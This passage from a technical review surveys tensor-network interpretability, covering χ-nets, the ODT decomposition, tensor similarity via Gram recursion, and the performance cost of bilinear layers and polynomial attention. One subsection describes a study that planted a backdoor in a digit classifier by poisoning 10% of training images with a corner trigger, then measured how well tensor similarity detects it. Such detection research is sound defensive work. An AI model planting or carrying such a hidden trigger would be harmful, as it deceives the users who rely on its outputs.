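Doubling the input of a bias-free three-layer stack multiplies its output by $2^8 = 256$, so training easily becomes unstable. CompInterp, the research project behind the networks in the next subsection, explains that dividing by an average over many inputs doesn't fix the instability, because some inputs are much longer than others. Its tutorial recommends dividing each vector by its own length.

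This division is not a polynomial operation, but in a network without biases it often affects only the overall scale. For a residual layer that normalises its input,

$$x + B\Big(\frac{x}{|x|}, \frac{x}{|x|}\Big) = \frac{|x|^2\, x + B(x,x)}{|x|^2} .$$

The numerator is a polynomial, since $|x|^2$ is a sum of squares, and the denominator is a positive number that rescales every output equally. The same step works for each later layer, except that the degree of the numerator now triples instead of doubling. The polynomial therefore determines which token gets the highest score, but the model's confidence also depends on the denominator.

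Riggs likewise treats RMSNorm, the usual form of this normalisation, as a tensor network. But Riggs's models also normalise queries and keys, so each attended token has a different square root in its denominator, and no common factor can be factored out of the sum.

### χ-nets

Dooms and colleagues designed the χ-net architecture so that the whole network is one such tree. An embedding matrix maps the input to $h$ numbers, a stack of bilinear layers transforms them, and an unembedding matrix computes the scores. They append a constant 1 to the input because otherwise every term would have degree exactly $2^L$, and many real tasks depend on lower-degree terms. During training they normalise by a single average, which they later multiply into a neighbouring weight matrix, so the finished network is exactly polynomial.

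Gauge freedom makes the coordinates at each connection between layers arbitrary, so Dooms and colleagues choose ones that rank the directions there by their importance to the whole network. Their algorithm, called ODT, has three steps:

1. **Orthogonalise, from the input upwards.** Unfold a layer's tensor into a matrix with one row per output and factor it as $RQ$, where the rows of $Q$ are perpendicular and have length one. Keep $Q$ as the new layer and multiply $R$ into both inputs of the next layer.
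2. **Diagonalise, from the output downwards.** At each connection, compute a matrix that measures how much every direction contributes to the squared size of the entire tensor. Its eigenvectors are the new coordinates.
3. **Truncate.** Drop the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

An SVD of each layer by itself would keep a direction with large weights even if all later layers ignored it.

The running time grows as $Lh^4$, but memory is the tighter limit because the algorithm builds each layer's full tensor, which has about $h^3$ entries. The connections of a three-layer network appear 15 times in the unfolded tree, and the errors from truncating them can add up. To guarantee a relative error of at most 10% in the whole tensor, each truncation may discard at most a fifteenth of 1% of its squared size. Dooms and colleagues leave a similar bound on the network's loss for future work.

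### A three-layer network that is nearly linear until its last layer

Dooms and colleagues tested χ-nets on SVHN, a set of house-number digits cropped from Google Street View photographs. The accuracy of χ-nets rose from 83.8% with one layer to 86.5% with four, while that of comparable ReLU networks rose from 85.7% to 88.0%. A linear model reached only 23%.

They then decomposed a three-layer network with 256 dimensions at each connection. ODT could remove about 70% of the dimensions without lowering accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop. The table compares the effective number of dimensions under ODT and under separate SVDs of the layers. Directions with little weight add little to this number.

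| Connection | Separate SVDs | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

No single layer has low rank, so we see the simple structure only when we consider all layers together. This is the best evidence so far that the second premise, simple structure, can hold for a whole network.

The structure is surprisingly shallow, because about 90% of the weight in the first two layers belongs to linear terms, the products with the constant 1. Dooms and colleagues could therefore compute the last layer's eigenvectors for each digit, as Pearce and colleagues do for one-layer models, and trace them back to the pixels as if the earlier layers were linear. The leading eigenvectors look like typical digits. Those with negative eigenvalues tend to show a stroke that would turn the digit into another,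 as in the one-layer models.

The 90% figure depends on the units of the input. Measuring pixel brightness from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 would shrink the weights of the quadratic terms far more than those of the linear ones, without changing what the network does. Replacing the first two layers with linear maps and measuring accuracy would be a better test. The accuracies do support the same conclusion, since a single bilinear layer already reaches 83.8% and two more add only 1.6 percentage points. But a task that needs so little depth can't show whether the method makes deep computations readable, and Dooms and colleagues expect complex interactions across several layers to be harder to interpret.

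In the discussion of a post by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, Riggs writes that truncation leaves fewer directions per layer, but almost every remaining direction depends on almost every direction in the layer before. Later features are therefore hard to explain in terms of earlier ones. Rotating the axes helps only somewhat, because they have to stay perpendicular. Block-term decomposition groups everything that writes to the same output direction, and Riggs considers it closer to what is needed than CP or Tucker.

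### The inner product of two whole networks

The tree also allows us to compare two networks. The inner product of two tensors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and for outer products it splits into factors:

$$\langle S \otimes S',\; T \otimes T' \rangle = \langle S, T\rangle\, \langle S', T'\rangle .$$

Take two networks $P$ and $Q$, cut off after the same number of layers. Let $G_{kl}$ be the inner product between the tensor for output $k$ of $P$ and the tensor for output $l$ of $Q$. If the next layers have symmetrised tensors $C^P$ and $C^Q$, each new output's tensor is a weighted sum of outer products of two old ones, so

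$$G^{\text{new}}_{mn} = \sum_{k,k',l,l'} C^P_{mkk'}\, C^Q_{nll'}\; G_{kl}\, G_{k'l'} .$$

We start with the identity matrix for the inputs, apply the formula once per layer and add up the diagonal of the last matrix. The result is the inner product of the two whole networks. A matrix of inner products is called a Gram matrix, hence the name Gram recursion. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write each step directly in terms of the weight matrices, here with the subscripts marking the network:

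$$G^{\text{new}} = \tfrac12\, D_P \Big[ (L_P G L_Q^\top) \odot (R_P G R_Q^\top) + (L_P G R_Q^\top) \odot (R_P G L_Q^\top) \Big] D_Q^\top .$$

They omit the factor ½, which cancels when they normalise the result. For two networks with three layers, 512 dimensions and 2,048 hidden units, the calculation takes about 37 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

Here is a pair small enough to check by hand:

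| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | $y_1 = x_1^2,\; y_2 = x_1x_2$ | $y_1y_2$ | $x_1^3x_2$ |
| $Q$ | $y_1 = x_1^2,\; y_2 = x_1^2 + x_1x_2$ | $y_1y_2$ | $x_1^4 + x_1^3x_2$ |

The symmetrised matrices of the three quadratic forms are

$$x_1^2: \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x_1x_2: \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x_1^2 + x_1x_2: \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

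Multiplying matching entries and adding gives the inner products after layer 1, with a row for each output of $P$ and a column for each output of $Q$:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Layer 2 multiplies the two outputs in both networks, so the recursion gives

$$\langle P, Q \rangle = \tfrac12\,(G_{11}G_{22} + G_{12}G_{21}) = \tfrac14 .$$

The full tensors have 16 entries each. The tensor for $x_1^3x_2$ has four nonzero entries, each equal to ¼. The tensor for $x_1^4 + x_1^3x_2$ has the same four entries and an additional entry of 1. Their inner product is again ¼.

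### Tensor similarity

Dividing the inner product by the norms of both tensors gives a cosine between $-1$ and 1, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call tensor similarity. In the example, the recursion gives $\langle P,P\rangle = \tfrac14$ and $\langle Q,Q\rangle = \tfrac54$, so the similarity is $\tfrac14 / \sqrt{\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac54} \approx 0.45$.

For single bilinear layers, the measure equals 1 exactly when one layer's function is a positive multiple of the other's, because the symmetrised tensor and the function determine each other, and two nonzero vectors have cosine 1 only if one is a positive multiple of the other.

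Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also state the guarantee for deep networks, but there it holds in only one direction. A similarity of 1 still proves that two networks compute the same function up to scale, but a low similarity doesn't prove that they differ. This is because the method symmetrises each layer separately, not the whole tensor, to keep the tree intact. For example, one network can compute $x_1^2x_2^2$ by squaring $x_1x_2$, and another by multiplying $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$. The matrix for $x_1x_2$ has no nonzero entry in common with the matrices for $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, so $G$ is zero after the first layer and stays zero, which makes the similarity 0.

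Their appendix explains the restriction to separate layers, and their post calls the recursive calculation a very tight approximation. That may be true for checkpoints from the same training run, which probably divide the computation between layers in similar ways. Networks from different runs are more likely to resemble the example.

### The Gaussian metric

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also connect the measure to behaviour. Suppose all inputs are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. For two quadratic forms with symmetric matrices $S$ and $T$, the average product of the outputs is

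$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x^\top S x)(x^\top T x)\big] = 2\,\langle S, T\rangle + \operatorname{tr} S\; \operatorname{tr} T ,$$

where the trace $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. Using this average in place of the plain inner product gives the cosine similarity of the two layers' outputs over all Gaussian inputs, without sampling any. For $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, the plain similarity is 0, but the Gaussian similarity is ⅓, because neither output is ever negative.

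For higher degrees, the exact formula pairs up input indices in every possible way, which again requires symmetrising across the whole tree. The exact Gaussian similarity of $P$ and $Q$ is 0.35, compared with 0.45 from the recursion. For the two versions of $x_1^2x_2^2$, the exact similarity is 1, as it should be.

### Forgetting a digit

In their experiments, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues mostly compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. In one experiment, a network with a single bilinear layer learned the SVHN digits 0 to 4 and then the other five one at a time. They then trained it on the same ten digits again as a control, removed the 9s from the training data, and finally put them back.

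Tensor similarity separated the checkpoints trained with 9s from those trained without them. Restricting the tensor to one output gives a separate similarity score for each digit, and the score for 9 showed the clearest split. After 9s were removed from the training data, the part of the network that computes the output for 9 resembled its state before training on any 9s. Comparisons of the network's output scores and of its raw weights showed much weaker patterns.

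These checkpoints come from one training run, so comparing them hardly tests whether the measure is unaffected by gauge freedom. To test this better, the researchers took a second model with a different random seed and subtracted its tensor before it learned the digit 9 from its tensor afterwards. The first model's similarity to this difference rose when it learned the digit, fell when it forgot the digit and recovered when the 9s returned.

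### A planted backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues put a small black diamond in the upper right corner of 10% of the training images and labelled those images as 9. The trigger then worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%.

Each measure's score was the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the poisoning minus the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides. A higher score means the measure separates the two sides more sharply.

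| What they compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Tensors, all digits | 0.24 |
| Tensors, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity therefore detects a change that barely shows on clean images, though less clearly than a test that requires knowing the trigger. The figure of 0.43 also assumes some inside knowledge. The researchers concede in their post that choosing digit 9 in advance would be cheating, but say that tracing the change to individual outputs would point mostly to 9 and, to a lesser extent, 4.

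A defender would also need a trusted earlier checkpoint to compare with the finished model. Because ordinary training also changes a network's tensor, the defender would have to know how large a change to expect without a backdoor. The control stage in the forgetting experiment is reassuring here, since extra training on the same digits caused no comparable split.

### Modular addition and a small language model

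Networks that learn modular addition often memorise the training examples first and find a general rule much later, which is called grokking. In the experiment with addition modulo 113, tensor similarity divided training into three periods: the initial state, memorisation and the final solution. It also showed that the network was still reorganising long after it reached perfect accuracy on new examples. This result is independently supported by the Fourier frequencies that the network used to represent numbers as angles, which settled only near the end of training.

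The largest test used 101 checkpoints of the two-layer language model with bilinear attention and 2.9 million parameters. Tensor similarity divided its training into several periods separated by sharp transitions, while four other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The model's performance at predicting common short word sequences kept changing during most of training, so the periods could reflect real learning, but the study did not investigate what changed at the transitions.

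One of the four other measures compared the models' outputs on random Gaussian inputs, and an exact Gaussian metric should agree with it. The separate symmetrisation of layers, the model's normalisation and sampling error could all contribute to the disagreement. Two layers of bilinear attention give polynomials of degree up to 25, so comparing two of them involves averages of degree up to 50. In the simplest case, the average of $x^{50}$ for a Gaussian number $x$ comes mostly from values near 7 or $-7$, and only about one sample in 400 billion is that large. A sampled comparison would miss these values, while an exact formula gives them most of the weight, and neither describes typical text.

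### Does agreement on Gaussian inputs matter?

The guarantee for one layer needs no assumption about data, since equal functions agree on any inputs. But scores below 1 depend on how the inputs are distributed. We can measure this dependence by starting the Gram recursion with a covariance matrix in place of the identity. If $x_2$ in the tiny example is typically ten times smaller than $x_1$, the similarity of $x_1^3x_2$ and $x_1^4 + x_1^3x_2$ drops from 0.45 to 0.05. If $x_2$ is typically ten times larger, the similarity rises to 0.98. A score computed "without data" uses the identity, so it assumes that all input directions vary equally and independently.

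Modular addition violates this assumption badly. Each input marks one first number and one second number, so two different first numbers never occur together, and neither do two different second numbers. Leaving biases aside, 12,656 of the 25,651 distinct entries for each output belong to these impossible pairs. Those entries can change the similarity of two networks without changing either network's output on any valid input.

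Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how well tensor similarity works under other input distributions. They trained bilinear networks to find the position of the second-largest of four numbers, using nine distributions, five random seeds and 14 checkpoints per run. For eight distributions, including strongly correlated and spiky ones, tensor similarity had a correlation above 0.9 with the measured similarity of outputs. In the ninth, the last number was always $-10$. It was almost never the second-largest, which meant that many weights had no influence on the answers, and the correlation fell to 0.61.

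The exception is probably the most realistic of the nine distributions, since image pixels near a border may barely vary and text uses a tiny fraction of possible token sequences. With only four input numbers, the networks also have little room for unused directions, whereas a language model has many. The researchers point out another weakness of the test. A bias-free bilinear layer can't tell $x$ from $-x$, so networks trained on the six distributions symmetric around zero got at most about half of the answers right.

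A commenter on the post made a related objection that, in language models, most of the measured difference would come from random strings. Riggs replied that sensitivity to random strings is a feature, and that anyone who disagrees can use a covariance matrix from a dataset of interest. Both answers have merit, but a measure fitted to ordinary data could give almost no weight to a backdoor trigger, which is itself an unusual input.

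Ordinary networks lack an exact formula for this comparison, so *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (Lin, Herbst and Jegelka, 2026) trains a graph neural network to predict the similarity of layers in unseen models from their weights alone. The training data are many pairs of layers whose similarity was measured from activations. The method handles reordered hidden units and the gauge freedom of attention heads. Its predictions are good enough to suggest which layers are worth comparing directly, but they can't certify that two networks compute the same function, and they depend on the dataset used to measure the similarities.

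Even an exact test of equality would not show whether two networks work in the same way. The two networks for $x_1^2x_2^2$, for example, give the same outputs but compute different intermediate products. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats deciding whether two models share an interpretation as a separate problem.

### How much of a network researchers can read

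Tensor similarity can show when a network changed and which outputs the change affected, but Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain what the change was. Explaining that still requires working out the algorithm in the weights, and progress on this has been slow.

Riggs, a senior author of the tensor similarity paper, wrote in 2026 that reverse-engineering a language task and some toy algorithmic tasks was still very hard, even with all the advantages of tensor networks. Riggs also could not interpret a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small, so did not yet present such models as a safe alternative to ordinary ones. Because Riggs is one of the method's main advocates, this is strong evidence about its current state, but it is weaker evidence about what the method could achieve, since Riggs estimates that only four or five people work on it full time. CompInterp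 is still extending its methods from small image models to convolutional networks and transformers.

One response, proposed by Riggs, is to train tensor transformers on an artificial language whose rules the researchers write themselves, so they know what a correct analysis should find. In an early version, "alice" is followed by "sees" 70% of the time, by "helps" 20% and by "finds" 10%. Other rules link words at a distance. For example, if "beach" appeared up to eight words ago and the current word is "big", the next word is "at".

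Riggs trained a two-layer attention model on this language and found the word-pair frequencies directly in the product of the embedding and unembedding matrices. Two of the four long-distance rules were also easy to see, as positive entries in a query-key matrix. The other two had negative entries there, but these were multiplied by a negative factor in the output-value matrix, so their effect was positive. Someone looking only for large positive attention scores would have missed these two rules.

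## What polynomial layers cost in performance

Developers are unlikely to adopt layers that only multiply and add unless the resulting models are nearly as good as ordinary ones. Using such layers for the MLP seems to reduce performance only slightly in models of up to about a billion parameters. The performance loss for attention is less certain, and it probably grows with the length of the text.

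### Where the claim comes from

The claim that bilinear layers perform well goes back to Shazeer's 2020 comparison. The models had 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers and were trained to fill in missing stretches of text. They had equal numbers of parameters and differed only in the MLP layer. The table gives the loss (log-perplexity) on held-out text. ReGLU, GEGLU and GLU replace the swish in SwiGLU with ReLU, GELU and a sigmoid, respectively.

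| MLP layer | Loss after 65,536 steps | Loss after 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.997 | 1.677 |
| GLU | 1.982 | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | 1.960 | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | 1.953 | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | 1.942 | 1.633 |

After full training, the bilinear layer achieved 71% of the improvement from ReLU to SwiGLU. Its log-perplexity was 0.012 higher than SwiGLU's, which corresponds to about 1.2% higher perplexity. Shazeer fully trained each model only once, but repeated the shorter runs four times. Their standard deviation was 0.005 for the bilinear layer and 0.010 for SwiGLU. The gap is probably real, since it also appears in the shorter runs, but its size is uncertain.

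The bilinear layer also beat the sigmoid gate, although Dauphin and colleagues had found the reverse in convolutional networks. So we can't assume that a gate's nonlinearity always helps.

The results were less clear after Shazeer fine-tuned the models on language-understanding tests. On GLUE, the bilinear model averaged 83.79, ReLU 83.80 and SwiGLU 84.36. On the harder SuperGLUE, they scored 73.81, 72.76 and 74.56, respectively. The typical deviation between runs is about 0.2 points on GLUE and 0.4 on SuperGLUE, so the bilinear model shows an advantage over ReLU only on SuperGLUE.

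The benefit of gating itself held up in a separate study, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), where GEGLU lowered the final loss of a 223-million-parameter model from 1.865 to 1.807.

### Equal data or equal time

Pearce and colleagues compared three gated layers in versions of their six-layer TinyStories model:

| Held equal | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
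|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% fewer passes through the data. The advantage disappeared when both models had equal training time, because computing swish makes each step slower. Pearce and colleagues caution that more efficient code could change this result.

The time saved is probably smaller in large models, where matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing time. In *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs*, Hu (2026) replaced swish in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a faster cubic approximation, which raised training speed by 2.7%. Removing swish altogether might save a little more time, but perhaps not enough to offset a 6% data penalty.

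That penalty could grow with scale. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares SwiGLU with squared ReLU in models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. SwiGLU's advantage widened with size and reached 1% of the training loss, which could mean 20–25% faster pretraining, or 15–20% after allowing for SwiGLU's slower steps. In the TinyStories model, a gap of 1.2% was equivalent to only 6% of the data. Squared ReLU is not a bilinear layer, so this comparison doesn't show how the bilinear gap would change with scale, but it does suggest that a gap that looks negligible in a small model can add substantially to training time in a large one.

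Hu also ran longer comparisons of about 100 billion training tokens each. With the cubic approximation, the final loss was 0.079 higher in ordinary MLP layers but only 0.003 higher in routed experts, which are MLP layers that each process only some of the tokens. Layers that use this approximation are not tensors, because it applies different formulas to different ranges of inputs. In a third comparison, a polynomial version of sigmoid attention finished with a loss 0.107 lower than the original, and there is no obvious reason why an approximation should help that much. Each comparison used only one pair of runs, so differences of this size may partly reflect chance. They are much larger than the 0.012 difference between Shazeer's bilinear and SwiGLU models.

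Training stability is another open question. According to *PowLU* (2026), SwiGLU's quadratic growth can already make large language models hard to train. A bilinear layer also grows quadratically when the gate input is negative. If the gate input is −10 and the other factor is 10, SwiGLU returns about −0.005 and the bilinear layer returns −100. Small models may never have this problem.

### Converting a trained model

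Developers may not have to train a bilinear model from scratch. Swish belongs to a family of functions with an adjustable parameter $\beta$:

$$\text{swish}_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-\beta z}} .$$

At $\beta = 1$ this is the swish in SwiGLU, and at about 1.7 it is close to GELU. At $\beta = 0$ it is $z/2$, so the layer becomes bilinear, and we can absorb the factor ½ into the output matrix.

| $\beta$ | Value at $z = 3$ | Value at $z = -3$ |
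|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.86 | −0.14 |
| 0.5 | 2.45 | −0.55 |
| 0 | 1.50 | −1.50 |

The function changes a great deal, particularly for negative inputs that swish almost suppresses, so the model needs further training to adjust its weights.

Pearce and colleagues tried this on TinyLlama-1.1B, which had already been trained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered $\beta$ steadily to zero over 120 million tokens of web text and then trained for another 280 million. The converted model's loss ended up about 0.05 higher than that of a control model trained the same way with $\beta$ left at 1, and the gap was still shrinking. The conversion used about 0.013% as many tokens as the original training.

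The control is essential, as an earlier experiment by Pearce and colleagues makes clear:

| TinyLlama version | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.559 |
| Bilinear, after 105 million tokens | 2.450 |
| Bilinear, after 500 million tokens | 2.354 |
| Original with swish, after 105 million more tokens | 2.294 |

The bilinear versions beat the original only because they had adapted to the new text. The model that kept its swish also adapted, and it did better than the bilinear versions with about a fifth of the longer run's data. In this experiment, lowering $\beta$ gradually led to the same final loss as setting it to zero at once.

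A loss difference of 0.05 means about 5% higher perplexity, a larger gap than Shazeer found between models trained from scratch. Longer fine-tuning might close the gap, as Pearce and colleagues expect, but they tried only one schedule in the later experiment. They also left softmax attention in place, so the converted model as a whole is not a tensor network.

Conversion can produce a bilinear model, but studying that model is not a safe way to explain the original. Pearce and colleagues warn that conversion may change the model's knowledge and circuits unpredictably, and they recommend using the bilinear version as well as studying it.

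### Replacing attention too

Riggs trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on web text, one for each combination of bilinear or SwiGLU MLP layers with bilinear or softmax attention, and compared how much data they needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Changing the MLP layers made almost no difference. Bilinear attention did slightly worse than softmax, and the model with both bilinear MLP layers and bilinear attention needed about 4% more data.

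Tensor variants about the size of GPT-2 small did much worse. This may be because the performance penalty shrinks as models grow, but Riggs thinks the training code is the more likely cause, since its settings had been tuned for softmax attention at exactly that size. The experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Several other differences complicate the 4% figure:

| Difference in the setup | Effect on the comparison |
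|---|---|
| Bilinear attention has two sets of queries and keys, adding about 10% more parameters | Favours bilinear attention |
| Softmax ran on highly optimised GPU code, but Riggs assumed equal time per step | Hides a real speed advantage of softmax at present |
| The architecture and training settings came from a softmax model | Favours softmax |
| All queries and keys were normalised | Leaves the cost of a fully polynomial model unknown |

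Riggs tried to control for the extra parameters with differential attention, a published design that also has additional queries and keys. But it performed so badly that Riggs suspected poor settings or a bug, which made it useless as a control.

Overall, Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention. This range is a personal judgement, not a statistical interval, but it is a better guide than the 4% figure from one set of runs.

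### Longer texts and retrieval

In related designs, the performance cost also depends on the length of the text. *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention* (Gelada, Buckman et al., 2025) replaces the exponential in softmax with a power of the score. With a power of two, this is like bilinear attention with two identical sets of queries and keys. On texts of 65,536 tokens, the method reached a lower loss than softmax for the same amount of computation. Each training step needed less computation, so the model could take more of them. In speed tests at this length, it processed 3.3 to 8.6 times as many tokens per second as optimised softmax code, depending on the head size.

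Gelada and colleagues acknowledge that such long texts were an inefficient choice for their dataset. They also expect softmax attention to overtake their method with enough computation, because softmax attention keeps every earlier token available, while their method compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary.

*Conformal Transformations for Symmetric Power Transformers* (2025) reports a less favourable trend for the same family of methods, whose training performance fell further behind softmax as texts got longer. The decline was much worse with a power of two than with a power of four. The two studies are compatible because a method that improves less per training step can still do better with the same total compute if each step uses little enough of it.

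Higher powers need far more memory, however. In the second study, the running summary took up 39 megabytes with a power of two and 14 gigabytes with a power of four. A review, *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), concludes that matching softmax requires powers too large for exact calculation. Qin, Deng and colleagues therefore learn a compact approximation in *Learnable Low-Rank Polynomial Sketch for Effective Linear Attention* (2026). It outperformed other forms of linear attention, which is easier than matching softmax.

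Average loss can also hide specific weaknesses. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) cites a comparison of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, in which linear attention matched softmax on tests of linguistic ability but was consistently worse at retrieval, where a model has to find particular information in the text. The comparison didn't include bilinear attention, whose rank limit gives reason to expect a similar problem in long texts. Standard benchmarks might miss it. *PoM* (2026), which presents a polynomial replacement for attention, found that higher degrees made little difference, and attributes this to the short texts in common benchmarks.

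These designs also tend to keep some non-polynomial operations. Gelada and colleagues divide the attention weights by their sum, as does *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026), which uses a power of four in vision models. Their results therefore don't show how much performance would be lost without that division.

### The missing comparison

No test has yet compared a transformer with polynomial MLP layers and polynomial attention against a standard one at several sizes, with equal parameter counts, equally careful tuning, optimised code for both and repeated runs. Such a test would need to measure retrieval from long texts as well as loss. The small language model that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained doesn't provide this comparison, because it has no MLP layers and no softmax counterpart to compare it with.

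Riggs thinks interpreting these models is more urgent than measuring how they scale. That order makes sense if people would accept worse performance in exchange for a model they can understand.

### When a penalty might be worth paying

Riggs doubts that developers would use tensor networks for their most capable models if the performance penalty were as high as 50%. But some uses need reliability more than general ability. When an AI system writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check, failures do little harm because we can discard the bad proofs, but a failure in a self-driving car can kill someone. Riggs proposes training small tensor networks for single tasks where failures are dangerous, or distilling them from larger models. If researchers could fully reverse-engineer such networks, the networks' reliability might be valuable enough to draw investment away from general but unreliable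 AI.

The objection is that readable weights don't make a model reliable by themselves. Suppose an ordinary model fails in 10 out of a million cases and a tensor network fails in 12. Engineers would have to find and fix more than two of those 12 failures to make the tensor network more reliable. Knowing in advance where it fails could also help, since they could, for example, hand those cases to a person. Either benefit requires a better understanding than researchers have now, even of small tensor transformers. Riggs also expects that training a network to be easier to interpret would reduce its capabilities further, so the eventual performance loss could exceed the one measured so far.

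Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue more modestly that polynomial models would be useful as test beds for interpretability research even if they never matched standard models. A large performance penalty would be acceptable for this use, but the findings would have to carry over to networks with swish and softmax.

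## Tensor methods for networks that keep their nonlinearities

Most language models in use still have SwiGLU layers and softmax attention. To apply tensor methods to such networks, researchers have approximated a layer with a polynomial, frozen its nonlinear parts for one input, or left the network unchanged and looked for quadratic features in its activations.

### What breaks

Contracting a finite tensor with copies of the input gives a polynomial of fixed degree, and the standard nonlinearities aren't polynomials. Swish grows without bound for large positive inputs but approaches zero for large negative ones, while a nonconstant polynomial is unbounded in both directions. ReLU is zero for every negative input, but a nonzero polynomial in one variable has only finitely many zeros. Softmax weights vary but stay between 0 and 1, and a bounded polynomial must be constant.

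So no finite tensor reproduces such a layer for all inputs, unless the nonlinearities of its hidden units cancel. This is possible in SwiGLU, where two units with rows $(l, r)$ and $(-l, -r)$ and equal output weights sum to exactly $(l \cdot x)(r \cdot x)$, because $\text{swish}(z) - \text{swish}(-z) = z$. Trained weights are unlikely to pair up this way.

Near zero, the layer is close to a polynomial. The Taylor series of swish is

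$$\text{swish}(z) = \frac{z}{2} + \frac{z^2}{4} - \frac{z^4}{48} + \dots$$

so a SwiGLU unit computes

$$\text{swish}(l \cdot x)\,(r \cdot x) = \tfrac12 (l \cdot x)(r \cdot x) + \tfrac14 (l \cdot x)^2 (r \cdot x) - \dots$$

The Taylor series of swish around zero is $z/2 + z^2/4 - z^4/48 + \cdots$, so the first two terms turn a SwiGLU unit into half a bilinear unit plus a term that is cubic in the layer's input. Converting the layer to a bilinear one by fine-tuning removes everything after the first term. At $z = 0.5$, the first two terms give 0.3125, and swish is 0.311. At $z = 3$, they give 3.75, but swish is 2.86. Including the $z^4$ term changes 3.75 to 2.06, and the series doesn't converge for $|z| > \pi$.

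The cubic term is half as large as the bilinear term when $l \cdot x = 1$ and equally large when $l \cdot x = 2$, so we can't simply drop it. Keeping it requires a tensor with one more index. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, that tensor has 69 billion entries.

### Fitting a polynomial to a trained layer

A Taylor series is most accurate at a single point. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, instead look for the polynomial with the smallest average squared error over a distribution of inputs. They assume this distribution is a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians, because a Gaussian requires the fewest assumptions beyond the mean and covariance.

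The simplest case is an ordinary MLP layer $D\,\phi(Lx)$ whose inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Take one hidden unit with row $l$, and let $s = l \cdot x / |l|$, which also has mean 0 and variance 1. The unit's output depends on the input only through $s$. The components of $x$ perpendicular to $l$ are independent of $s$, so they can't improve the fit, and we only need a quadratic in $s$:

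$$\phi(|l|\,s) \approx c_0 + c_1 s + c_2 (s^2 - 1).$$

The functions $1$, $s$ and $s^2 - 1$ are uncorrelated, and the averages of their squares are 1, 1 and 2. We can therefore find each coefficient separately, as in any least-squares fit with uncorrelated variables:

$$c_0 = \mathbb{E}[\phi], \qquad c_1 = \mathbb{E}[\phi\, s], \qquad c_2 = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}[\phi\,(s^2 - 1)].$$

By Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussian variables, $c_1$ is also the average slope of $\phi(|l|\,s)$ and $c_2$ is half its average curvature. A Taylor series instead uses the slope and curvature at zero.

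The best quadratic for the whole layer is the sum of the units' quadratics, weighted by $D$. Its quadratic part for an output direction $u$ is

$$M_u = \sum_h (D^\top u)_h\, c_{2,h}\, \frac{l_h l_h^\top}{|l_h|^2} .$$

This is an interaction matrix, so we can compute its eigenvectors as for a bilinear layer. Belrose and Rigg also derive formulas for general Gaussian inputs, biases and gated layers. (Their printed formula for the quadratic case has a product where there should be a sum, evidently by mistake.)

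For swish and a row of length one, the fit is $0.031 + 0.5s + 0.175s^2$:

| $s$ | Swish | Taylor series to $s^2$ | Gaussian fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2.86 | 3.75 | 3.11 |
| −3 | −0.14 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 30.00 | 22.57 |

The Gaussian fit is slightly worse near zero and better further out, and it explains 99.5% of the variance of swish. But SwiGLU multiplies swish by a second linear function of the input. If the two linear functions $y$ and $w$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the best quadratic for $\text{swish}(y)\,w$ is $0.21w + 0.5yw$, which explains only 82% of the variance. Cubic terms explain almost all of the rest.

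The quadratic part of that fit is half of the bilinear unit we would get by deleting the swish. This partly justifies computing eigenvectors as if there were no gate, as Abohwo and Mosen did with their modified layer. The fit also shows what this approximation loses, since no quadratic can do better on such inputs.

#### Accuracy on digits

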